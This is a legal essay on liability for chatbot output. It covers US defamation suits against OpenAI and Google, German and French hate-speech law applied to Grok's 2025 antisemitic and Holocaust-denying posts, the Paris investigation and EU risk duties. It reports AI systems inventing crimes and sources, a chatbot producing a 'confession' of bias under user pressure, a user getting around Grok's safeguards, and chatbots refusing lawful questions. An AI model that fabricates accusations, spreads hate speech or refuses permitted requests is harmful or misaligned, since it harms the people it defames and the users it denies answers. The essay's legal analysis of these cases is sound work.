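The eighth and ninth suits in Volokh's count allege that a chatbot mischaracterised real events rather than inventing them. These plaintiffs will probably find it harder to prove that the statements were false. American courts generally overlook minor inaccuracies if the gist of a statement is true, and they don't treat a harsh judgement on true facts as a statement of fact.

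### Publication

Communication to a third party, which lawyers call "publication", does not require a large audience. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers write that an answer to a single user may be enough if the company counts as the speaker. According to Lambert, OpenAI argued at the start of the Walters case that ChatGPT's output was not publication at all. That argument has some force when a user dictates a text and the chatbot only writes it down, but it is weaker when a reporter asks a question, because the reporter learns the false claim from the answer.

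A more practical problem is proving that someone else saw the false statement, since a chatbot's answer appears on a private screen. A plaintiff who finds the statement by typing in his own name has proved only that he saw it himself. Robby Starbuck's case against Google shows how plaintiffs try to prove that others saw it too.

Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He alleges that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. His lawsuit, filed in October 2025, concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record, took part in the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021 and shot a man in the leg.

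According to Starbuck, his children and colleagues received such answers. He says a woman approached him to ask whether the assault allegations were true, and another person told him they believed the claim about the riot. He also alleges that Google's own chatbot "admitted" to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to treat the chatbot as a habitual fabricator but trust it on this point.

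On 24 July 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage, a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour, and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed. Adams held that it was possible the software kept track of its users and had reported the number correctly. She also ruled that Starbuck did not yet have to name the two people who had approached him, although his lawyer conceded at the hearing that identifying them might become a problem.

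The number is poor evidence because a language model does not normally have access to its operator's usage records, and it can invent a seven-digit figure just as it can invent a criminal conviction. But Google may well have the records, and Starbuck can now ask for them in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Access to discovery is the main benefit plaintiffs get from defeating a motion to dismiss.

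Google has also said publicly that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into a misleading answer. This could become a good defence against plaintiffs who deliberately provoke the false answer or ask friends to do so. It would not help if a stranger got the false answer by asking an ordinary question.

Defamation law is easier to apply when the user publishes the chatbot's false claim. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers note that if a reporter prints such a claim, the saved conversation is unusually good evidence of his fault, because it shows what he asked, what the chatbot answered and whether he tried to check the answer.

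### Negligence, actual malice and whose mind counts

In American law, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person generally has to prove negligence, which means that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court introduced this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of officials, and plaintiffs must meet it with "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than civil cases usually require. Despite its name, actual malice does not mean hostility, so an editor who detests a senator but honestly believes a story about him is true does not act with actual malice by publishing it.

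Some people are public figures only on certain subjects. The Georgia court found that Walters was a public figure at least on gun rights, because he had joined that debate voluntarily and his radio audience gave him a way to answer false claims. A well-known college football player might likewise be a public figure on football but a private person on most other subjects. It is arguable whether the player would be a public figure on the subject of their own drunk-driving arrest.

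Negligence can fit a chatbot reasonably well because it concerns the company's conduct in designing, testing and correcting the product. Actual malice fits badly. It depends on what somebody believed about a particular sentence, and nobody believed anything about the sentence that accused Walters of embezzlement. The model had computed a likely sequence of words, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers point out that it is implausible to say such a system "knew" the sequence was false or had serious doubts about it.

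Under Delaware precedent that Adams applied, a plaintiff who sues an institution must show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. It is not enough that the institution had the relevant information somewhere in its files. At a newspaper, these individuals are normally the reporter and the editor. At an AI company, they might be the engineers who trained the model, the staff who handle complaints, the lawyers who read a warning letter or the executives who approved the release. Adams deferred the question of who is responsible at an AI company because almost no case law addresses it. She observed that creating and managing such tools is a team effort, and she was not convinced that Google's legal department fell outside the responsible group.

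Before anyone complains, probably no human at the company knows of the false answer, so a public figure has almost no prospect of proving actual malice. This leaves a large gap in protection. Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* sets out two main ways to find fault nevertheless: the company's failure to act after notice of a specific falsehood, and negligent design.

### Failing to act after a complaint

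Under the theory of liability after notice, the football player first writes to the company and proves that he is not the man who was arrested. The people who read his letter then know that the accusation is false. If they could stop the chatbot from repeating it but choose not to, the company is giving later readers a statement it knows is false. A public figure could meet the actual malice standard this way.

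Starbuck relies on this argument. He complained publicly on X in December 2023, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. In February 2024, he says, she told him that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He later sent two letters, which Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his lawsuit came after the second letter. Adams held that these allegations might support actual malice, since the letters could have identified the same false claims and reached people able to correct them. Adams had not seen the letters, which neither side had filed.

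James Keene alleges a longer series of false statements. He went from prison to working as an FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. According to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI litigation, he alleges that Google stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence without parole. Google cited Wikipedia, where he says no such claim appeared. A later answer added that he had murdered three women. Keene complained twice that month and again after another answer on 27 June. He says Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

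In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois let part of Keene's case against Google proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. He also found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, so Google could not win on that ground yet. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. It includes an AI Overview from 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, that again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in North Carolina. Another in July called him a drug and gun dealer, and one in late September called him a former drug "kingpin". Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported this on 15 October.

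Quinn Emanuel's lawyers object to this theory because courts normally measure fault at the time of publication. A newspaper that honestly prints a false story does not acquire actual malice by later learning the truth. But unlike a newspaper story, which is published once, a chatbot's answer is written anew for each user. The answer Google's software gave somebody in June 2026, that Keene was serving a life sentence, was arguably a new publication, and his complaints were by then a year old.

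It is harder to say what the company knew. A complaint about one false statement does not give the company knowledge of the next. Starbuck's early complaints concerned Bard and a supposed link to a white supremacist, not a shooting. In Keene's case, the repeated claim about a life sentence is good evidence for the theory, but "kingpin" is a different claim about a man who did go to prison. A plaintiff could reply that if a company knows its software keeps inventing crimes about one person and lets it continue, the company is reckless about the next invention too. That knowledge is more specific than knowing that chatbots make mistakes in general, which the Georgia court found insufficient, but no American court has yet decided on evidence whether it is specific enough.

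A complaint can also be wrong. Guilty people deny accusations, and a provider that believed every denial would help them hide the truth. American courts therefore do not treat a denial as proof that the publisher knew the statement was false. This objection is strongest when the truth depends on disputed testimony, and weak when an answer cites Wikipedia for a claim about a life sentence and anyone can open the article. Starbuck also alleges that Google's tools made up their sources. Adams noted that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice, although in those cases a person fabricated the material.

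Finally, Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding precedent that required Starbuck to do so at the outset. The question will matter later, because a company that tried hard and failed looks much less reckless than one that ignored the letter. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers therefore advise AI companies to set up a procedure for answering complaints. The theory also gives companies some reason to avoid learning about errors.

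### The chatbot's supposed confession

Starbuck also alleges that Google's chatbot, when questioned, generated an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. If that admission were true, he would hardly need the warning letters, because Google would have intended the falsehoods. Google replied that somebody had manipulated the chatbot into writing it.

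Adams let the allegation stand. She called the theory sensational but, without any evidence before her, would not rule out that the software could examine its own design and report on it accurately. Her ruling was procedural, and the premise is very unlikely to survive expert testimony. A model has no record of its developers' motives to consult. A user who presses it about political bias can get an admission for much the same reason that Riehl got a summary of a document the model could not open. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) treats such admissions as misleading distractions, but accepts that continued false answers after notice might show actual malice.

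The ruling as a whole should not carry too much weight. Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* discusses how unusually permissive Delaware's rules are at the motion-to-dismiss stage. Google had also agreed to assume, for its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss but lost sixteen months later. Keene's progress may be more significant because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible.

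### Negligent design

Under the theory of negligent design, liability depends on whether the company built and operated the product with reasonable care, regardless of whether anyone complained. Courts do something similar in product liability cases when they consider whether a manufacturer could have made a saw with a guard. The theory mainly helps private plaintiffs, because carelessness alone does not amount to actual malice.

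Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, since it knew that the model would hallucinate. The Georgia court answered that this would amount to strict liability, meaning that any developer offering a language model would be liable for every false answer, however careful it had been. The court also noted that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes, as every newspaper does.

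A plaintiff would have a better argument if they identified a particular safeguard the company left out. For example, software could check whether quoted words appear on the cited page and remove them if they don't. It could also check whether another person has the same name before an answer mentions a conviction. Neither check requires a perfectly accurate model, so a court could demand them without forbidding the product.

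A common American test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947. Suppose that a safeguard costs $C$ a year and lowers the probability of a certain harm from $q$ to $q'$, and that the harm to the victim is $H$. Leaving out the safeguard is then negligent if

$$C < (q - q')\,H.$$

This resembles the earlier model of a company's own decision, except that $H$ is the victim's loss, while $L$ was the company's expected bill. A false accusation may end a private person's career yet cost the company nothing if that person cannot afford a lawyer. Negligence law is supposed to make the company act as if it bore $H$ itself.

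Defamation courts often use a different standard. The Georgia court asked what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession would have done, and Walters had offered no evidence on this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no one to contradict him. The court did not have to consider whether a specific additional check would have been worthwhile.

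Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice. OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the standard by which a court judges it, while a smaller company may fall short for lack of resources. American courts have held in other fields that a whole industry can be careless, but to prove this, a plaintiff needs engineers as witnesses and access to the company's tests. Disputes about the proper standard are also expensive for the defence. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side, in a lawsuit he considered hopeless from the start.

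Disclaimers also bear on whether the company was at fault. The Georgia court treated OpenAI's warnings as part of the care the company had taken, and Google argued in Delaware that its warnings ruled out actual malice. A warning reduces some harm, since a cautious user may check the answer. But the person defamed never agreed to the terms of use and cannot protect himself by reading them, so a warning is a poor substitute for a safeguard that would have stopped the accusation.

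### Harm and the Wolf River case

Many American states let a jury presume that certain accusations, such as an accusation of a crime, caused harm. But if the statement concerns a matter of public interest, even a private plaintiff may have to prove actual malice before the jury can presume harm, according to lawyers at Quinn Emanuel. A plaintiff who cannot do so must prove actual harm.

Walters testified that the answer had not damaged him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual loss, which the court held was enough to rebut any presumption of harm. Georgia law also denied him punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. Starbuck, however, says he fears that someone who believes the accusations will attack him or his family, and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, does not presume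 harm, but Adams found that emotional distress is sufficient there.

The case with the most concrete losses is that of Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer whose legal name is LTL LED. It sued Google in March 2025 because AI Overviews had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The overviews cited several sources, but according to the company, none of them contained the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March after reading the results, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that they were false. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that some of Google's answers also advised people to file complaints against Wolf River with the attorney general, and that several customers did so.

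Wolf River claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and puts its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The cancelled contracts it documents total hundreds of thousands of dollars. To recover close to the full sum, it will have to show that many other customers stayed away because of the overviews rather than prices, competitors or ordinary reviews.

Volokh considers this libel claim against Google much stronger than earlier ones, since the company has evidence of financial loss and does not appear to be a public figure (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). If it is not a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence, at least to recover its actual losses. Google wanted a federal court to hear the case, as large companies usually do, partly because they fear that state courts favour local plaintiffs. It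 had thirty days to file for the move after receiving a letter naming the $24.7 million on 14 March 2025, but did not file until 9 June. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to the Minnesota state court without ruling on defamation.

Before suing Google, Starbuck sued Meta over similar false claims and settled. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) advises future plaintiffs to collect evidence that people saw, believed and acted on the false answer, and to record every time the chatbot repeats it after the company has been notified.

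### The same falsehood under German law

German law requires much less of a plaintiff who only wants the statement to stop. The table compares the two systems on the points that have mattered most in the chatbot cases.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A private plaintiff must generally prove negligence, and a public figure actual malice. | A plaintiff needs no proof of fault for an order to stop. Damages require intent or negligence. |
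| Burden of proof | The plaintiff must usually prove falsity as well as fault, and needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. | A defendant who spreads a seriously damaging factual claim generally has to prove it true. |
| Disclaimers | They helped OpenAI in Georgia. Judges in Delaware and Illinois left the question open. | The Munich court did not accept that users could check the links. The Berlin court thought users understood the format without a disclaimer. |
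| Main remedy | Damages, usually after years of litigation. | An order to stop, often within months, backed by fines or detention. |

For each breach of the Munich order, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 or the detention of its managers for up to six months, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google would pay any fine to the state, not to the publishers.

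The practical difference is clearest in the Wolf River and Munich cases, whose facts are very similar. The Munich publishers got a court order less than four months after they complained, without having to prove negligence or any lost sales. Ten months after Wolf River sued, the American judges had decided only which court should hear the case. But Wolf River could receive a large sum if it wins, while the publishers asked for no money.

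## When a chatbot's output is illegal hate speech

Robby Starbuck, Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers went to court themselves, but hate speech is usually a matter for public prosecutors, who must prove a crime and identify a person who committed it. In July and November 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published posts that would very probably have been crimes in Germany and France if a person had written them. French judges have been investigating the November posts, along with many other matters, since May 2026.

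### What the statutes punish

The EU framework decision of 2008 creates no offence of its own, so prosecutors rely on national law. In Germany that is mainly section 130 of the Criminal Code, which contains several offences:

- Subsection 1 covers inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or another section of the population, calling for violent or arbitrary measures against it, and attacking its members' human dignity with insults or malicious slurs. The penalty is three months to five years in prison.
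- Subsection 2 covers spreading such content, making it available to the public, or supplying it to anyone under 18 (up to three years or a fine).
- Subsection 3 covers publicly approving of, denying or downplaying the Nazi genocide (up to five years or a fine).
- Subsection 4 covers publicly approving of, glorifying or justifying Nazi rule in a way that violates the dignity of its victims (up to three years or a fine).
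- Subsection 5 covers publicly approving of, denying or grossly trivialising other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, if the statement is likely to stir up hatred or violence (up to three years or a fine).

The German parliament adopted the current subsection 5 in October 2022, according to its research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages. The framework decision had already led Germany to rewrite subsection 1. The original wording mentioned only "segments of the population", as the anti-discrimination group BUG explains, and did not expressly protect an individual attacked for belonging to one.

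Subsections 1, 3 and 5 also require that the statement be suited to disturb the public peace. Nobody can measure that, so judges have considerable discretion, but they are supposed to consider the statement's effect. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction of a former leader of the party Die Rechte who had called online for a boycott of Jewish organisations. According to the criminal law journal HRRS's summary of the decision, the lower courts had rightly relied on the effect of his statements rather than his ideology. Judges can assess the effect of a text just as well when software wrote it.

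German law may soon prohibit more speech. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposed adding denial of Israel's right to exist to section 130, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat will Leugnung von Israels Existenzrecht bestrafen* (2026). Rath (2026), in *Strafrechtsverschärfung*, describes a government bill under which people sentenced to at least a year for incitement could lose the right to stand for election. The Bundesrat's proposal matters more for chatbots because, if it became law, a filter designed around section 130 would have to classify answers about a current political dispute.

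France's hate speech rules are in its press freedom law of 29 July 1881. Article 24 punishes public incitement to discrimination, hatred or violence against people because of their origin, ethnicity, nation, race or religion, and another paragraph of the article covers grounds such as sex, sexual orientation and disability. Article 24 bis, added in 1990, punishes anyone who publicly contests the Nazi crimes against humanity. Both offences carry up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Neither article requires a threat to the public peace, so a French prosecutor has less to prove than a German one.

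In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader. A television crew had filmed him at a rally where he spoke of possible "revengeance" and others abused Black people and Jews. Under the Court's test, the state may punish a call for violence or law-breaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the justices refused to recognise a separate exception for speech that demeans people because of their race or religion. Holocaust denial is lawful, but the state can still punish threats against particular people.

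Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output in the same way. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that such output is speech. The question hardly matters for hate speech at present, because American prosecutors have almost no laws like Germany's or France's to use against it.

### Grok's posts of July and November 2025

Grok has its own account on X and answers users who mention it. On 8 July 2025 an account named Cindy Steinberg cheered the deadly floods in Texas because the victims were "future fascists". According to press reports reproduced in dokmz's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* (2025), Grok replied that leftists who spread hatred of white people often have Ashkenazi Jewish surnames like Steinberg. When a user asked who could best deal with this problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler, saying he would "handle it decisively,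 every damn time". It went on to call itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain.

xAI had just changed Grok's instructions. On 6 July it added lines to the published system prompt telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed another change, this one in the software around the model, which had been live for about 16 hours. It had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. If the posts in a thread were hateful, that last instruction was an invitation to write more of the same.

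xAI deleted posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a time, and removed both the new line about political incorrectness and the old instructions. It also announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. A Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts that week too, though over insults to President Erdoğan and others.

The second episode began on 17 November, under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok wrote in French that the plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus, with ventilation suited to that purpose "rather than for mass executions". The Jewish Chronicle (2025) notes that this closely resembles the claims of the Holocaust denier David Irving. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the post was still online two days later, with a million views.

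Later posts on the Grok account said that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and pointed to the evidence that the Nazis murdered more than a million people at Auschwitz. X did not add an explanation, the news agency AP reported. When AP's reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, its answers appeared accurate. The correction did not come with an explanation of the cause as detailed as the July apology, so it is hard to tell whether someone had changed the system or the model had produced a different answer without any change.

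The November post fits Article 24 bis and subsection 3 closely, while the July posts are closer to incitement. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, conspiracy narratives can fall under subsection 1 when they reinforce resentment against a minority such as Jews and at least implicitly incite violence against it. Claiming that Jews are behind hatred of white people, then praising Hitler's way of dealing with Jews, comes close to inciting violence openly. All of these posts would be lawful in the United States because none urged readers towards any imminent act.

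### Private chats and public posts

All the offences in the French law of 1881 and most of those in section 130 require some form of publicity. A reply on X meets this requirement because anyone can read it, but far smaller audiences have been enough. In April 2014 two football fans outside Dortmund's stadium sang about building an underground line to Auschwitz, loudly enough for bystanders to hear. The courts convicted them of incitement, as juraexamen.info's *OLG Hamm* describes.

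A private chat normally doesn't count as public. German courts ask whether a statement could reach an indefinite number of people, or a larger group with no personal ties to one another, and a chat with one user doesn't meet that test. The French law lists the means of publication that count, and its catch-all category covers only electronic communication "to the public", which excludes private correspondence.

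German law has two exceptions that could matter for chatbots. Subsection 2 covers supplying hateful content to a person under 18, even a single reader. It also covers producing such content with the aim of spreading it, so a user who has a chatbot draft an antisemitic leaflet for distribution can commit an offence before anyone else sees it. In France, a regulation makes even non-public incitement to racial hatred a petty offence, with a fine of up to €1,500.

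A prosecutor could also argue that a chatbot makes a denial available to the public if it reliably gives the same one to anybody who asks, much as a recorded telephone message would. This argument has some force if the developer built the chatbot for that purpose, but it is weak for a general model that produces the text only occasionally, in varying words, and after a user has tried hard to get it.

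Grok is available both inside X and as a separate service, so its operator has to deal with both public and private output. In a 2026 test published by INACH, a network of organisations against online hate, Grok generated Nazi symbols, and testers could get it to create or compile material denying the Holocaust. Restrictions seemed looser than in earlier tests. If Grok produces such a text in a private window, the user decides whether to make it public, whereas Grok itself makes the text public when it replies on X.

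### Intent when no person wrote the text

The Hamburg court could order xAI to stop repeating its claim about Campact without finding that anyone acted intentionally. A criminal conviction under section 130 does require intent, because German law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly says so, and that section does not. French law also requires intent for offences of this seriousness. A language model has no intent in the legal sense, so a prosecutor must prove that a person had it.

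The user is the easiest party to hold responsible. Somebody who steers Grok into denying the Holocaust in front of X's readers is using the software to spread the denial, but somebody who asks an honest question and gets a denial has done nothing wrong. Providers naturally prefer to blame their users. In July 2026 xAI sued a user, alleging that they had got around Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports. Getting around safeguards does not explain the July 2025 posts, which xAI blamed on its own instructions.

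A deployer is unlikely to commit an offence if its chatbot's hateful output is private and unintended, as when a clinic's chatbot insults a patient's religion in a private chat and nobody at the clinic wanted it to. An offence is more likely if the chatbot posts in public and staff leave it running after they learn what it writes.

It is harder to decide whether people at the provider acted with intent. Under German law, a person can act intentionally without wanting the result, if they regard it as a real possibility and accept it. Lawyers call this conditional intent. Someone who sincerely trusts that things will go well is merely negligent, even if that trust is foolish. An engineer who loosens Grok's instructions expecting blunter jokes therefore lacks intent, but one who releases the loosened version after seeing it praise Hitler in testing probably has it.

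The November episode is potentially more serious for xAI's managers than the July one, because by then everybody at the company knew that Grok could publish antisemitic text to a mass audience. A prosecutor can argue that by letting it keep posting without effective checks, the managers accepted that it could happen again. The defence would answer that xAI had removed the cause it found in July and that a reply about ventilation at Auschwitz was a different failure. Starbuck and Keene face the same difficulty in their defamation suits. The two days the post stayed online may be easier to judge, if investigators can show who knew about it and could have deleted it.

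German scholars have examined a related question about sexual images of children. The study *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concludes that providers have no guaranteed immunity from prosecution, according to the University of Passau. Its lead author says that developers must adopt clear technical and legal protections. The study's reasoning about what a provider accepts when it omits safeguards could also apply to hate speech. The rest applies less well, because the law punishes even possessing such images, while hateful text is mostly legal until it reaches the public.

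German criminal courts cannot convict a company, but the law on regulatory offences allows fines of up to €10 million against a company for a manager's crime or poor supervision. A large provider can afford that, and a manager's own conviction would be the greater threat.

### The Paris investigation

The Paris case began with allegations of foreign interference, not hate speech. On 12 January 2025 prosecutors received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, alleging that X's algorithm had been used for such interference. In July they handed the inquiry to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, according to a press release from the prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Musk denied the accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

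Hate speech became part of the investigation in November because of Grok's post about Auschwitz. Several ministers reported the post to the prosecutor as "manifestly illicit", under a rule that obliges officials to report possible crimes. Two French rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint. Officials also alerted the French digital regulator to possible breaches of the DSA. The European Commission later opened its own inquiry into Grok under the same law. The prosecutor's office told AP that investigators would examine how the AI works.

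On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices with Europol present. Prosecutors announced the same day that they had summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the people who had managed the platform in fact and in law (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Neither attended. US justice department officials had reportedly refused to help with the investigation, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory.

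The prosecutor's office then formally applied for a judicial investigation on 6 May and announced it on 7 May. Investigating judges took charge of the case. Prosecutors want them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

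Most of the file has nothing to do with hate speech. The offences in the lists from the Parquet de Paris and the website Tech Policy Press fall into these groups:

| Subject | Alleged offences |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | Contesting crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok" |
| Sexual images | Complicity in possessing child abuse images, distributing them as an organised group, and distributing sexual deepfakes |
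| Data and algorithms | Unlawful collection and insecure processing of personal data, fraudulent extraction of data, breach of the secrecy of correspondence, and falsifying how a data system operates |
| The platform | Running an online platform to enable illegal transactions |

The list does not include incitement to hatred, the natural charge for the July posts. In their wider account, the prosecutors do allege that Grok let users generate hate speech, and they cite experts who believe that safeguards could have prevented it, according to a news explainer on the site of the radio station WDEZ. They also accuse X of withholding basic subscriber data in several hate speech and antisemitism cases. That complaint is about human users whom the police were trying to identify, so it adds little to the case over Grok's own words. The warning that prosecutors sent to American authorities in March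 also adds little, because it concerned the suspicion that somebody had stoked the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI (Fortune, 2026).

The hate speech allegation also raises legal difficulties. AP's report in Newsday describes it as complicity in denial by Grok. Complicity requires that somebody committed the main offence, and software cannot commit an offence. French law sets an order of suspects for online publications. Prosecutors pursue the publication director if the message was fixed before publication, otherwise the author, and if there is no author, the "producer" of the service. The producer seems to fit a post that no human wrote, but France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2011 that a site's creator is not liable as producer merely for the content of a user's message that he did not know about in advance. The judges may have to decide whether the same protection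 applies when the company's own software generated the message.

These rules also exempt companies from criminal liability for the offences they cover. This could shield X Corp and xAI from the Holocaust denial charge, but not from the charges over images and data. Musk would be hard to extradite on the denial charge, because extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and Holocaust denial is not a crime in the United States.

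In late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, the prosecutor who leads the Paris cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) mentions no decision by the judges. By then the case had not led to a trial or to a ruling on whether a chatbot's operator can be guilty of Holocaust denial.

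### Four hard requests

Hateful words also appear in requests with a legitimate purpose. As long as the answer stays in a private chat with an adult, the provider faces little risk under criminal law in any of the three countries. The legal differences between the countries appear when the user publishes the answer.

Suppose a historian wants a translation of a speech by Joseph Goebbels. German law exempts an act from the spreading, denial and glorification offences in section 130 when it serves research, teaching, art, civic education or reporting on history. The historian can print the speech in an annotated edition, but somebody who posts the same translation approvingly on a neo-Nazi channel cannot rely on the exemption. The French law has no such list, and judges look at the purpose and presentation of the publication. In 1979 a Paris appeal court allowed a publisher to sell *Mein Kampf*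 if it carried a warning text. In the United States both the historian and the neo-Nazi may publish. A chatbot receives the same request from both, and usually has only the user's word for the purpose.

A novelist who asks for dialogue for a racist character is also fairly safe. A reader can tell the character's opinions from the author's, and the German exemption for art applies to most of section 130. The exemption does not expressly cover subsection 1, and artistic freedom is limited there because Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held, in a decision that HRRS published, that other basic rights must yield when a statement attacks human dignity. A pamphlet with a thin plot added would therefore still be punishable. A French judge would similarly ask whether the book itself incites hatred. American law protects both the novel and the pamphlet.

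A moderation team might give a chatbot a thousand posts and ask which are illegal. Labeling them is lawful in all three countries because it publishes nothing, but the correct labels depend on the country. Grok's sentence about Auschwitz is illegal in France and very probably illegal in Germany, where a court would also consider the public peace. It is lawful in the United States, though X's own rules forbid it. Claims that mix false history with political opinion are harder to label because German courts protect them in cases of doubt, according to *JUSTICE*. A model that doesn't know which country's law applies will mislabel many posts, even if it understands the text well.

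The last user wants a crude argument that the country is full and that the government should deport every immigrant without papers. All three countries allow this argument. The legal risk begins when the text targets people rather than policy. In Germany, calling immigrants vermin would attack their human dignity, though subsection 1 applies only if the group is part of the population in Germany. French law is somewhat broader because it also punishes incitement to discrimination, so urging landlords to turn away Algerians could be illegal.

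French courts tolerate a good deal of contempt. In 2002 a Paris court acquitted the novelist Michel Houellebecq, who had called Islam the stupidest religion, because despising a religion is different from inciting hatred of its believers. But in 2022 another Paris court convicted the politician Éric Zemmour for calling unaccompanied migrant children thieves, murderers and rapists. A user could turn a lawful text into something like Zemmour's statement by asking a chatbot to make the argument punchier. In the United States, the user could legally publish either version.

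## The Digital Services Act and the duty to manage risk

A French court could convict someone over Grok's post about Auschwitz only if it found that the person had acted with intent. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine X if the company failed to study the risks of adding a chatbot to its network or did too little about them. The Commission doesn't have to identify a guilty employee or prove that a particular post was a crime.

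The duty to manage risk covers how a service works across millions of conversations, while defamation and hate speech law apply to individual statements. A provider can breach the duty before anyone complains, and it can comply even if its chatbot still gives some false answers. By contrast, Google would breach the Munich order by repeating a single forbidden claim.

The football player would gain little from the DSA directly. A fine would not compensate him, and case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a company for breaching the regulation (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act: summary and links*). But the DSA depends on defamation and hate speech law because it does not itself list forbidden statements. It defines "illegal content" as whatever EU law or a member state's law prohibits, so section 130 of the German Criminal Code helps determine what a large service has to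 look for in Germany.

### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Under Article 34, such a company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service and "related systems". It must do so at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risks:

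1. the dissemination of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. These can include changes to the service's design, terms of use, moderation and algorithms, but the company chooses which measures to take.

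Freedom of expression and information is one of the fundamental rights that Article 34 names in the second group, alongside human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination. Article 35 requires companies to give particular consideration to how their countermeasures affect such rights. A chatbot that declined every question about immigration would produce less incitement, but it would also keep lawful information from its users, and the company would have to assess that risk. Article 34 thus gives the company a legal reason to consider users who lose a truthful answer, whom it could largely ignore if it looked only at its own costs.

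That protection is weaker in practice than on paper. Hateful answers attract publicity and anger from politicians, while a refusal usually only mildly irritates one user. The DSA gives people a right to an explanation and a complaint procedure when a social network removes their posts, but these rights do not extend to search engines. A user whose question a chatbot refuses therefore depends on the Commission choosing to look into refusals generally.

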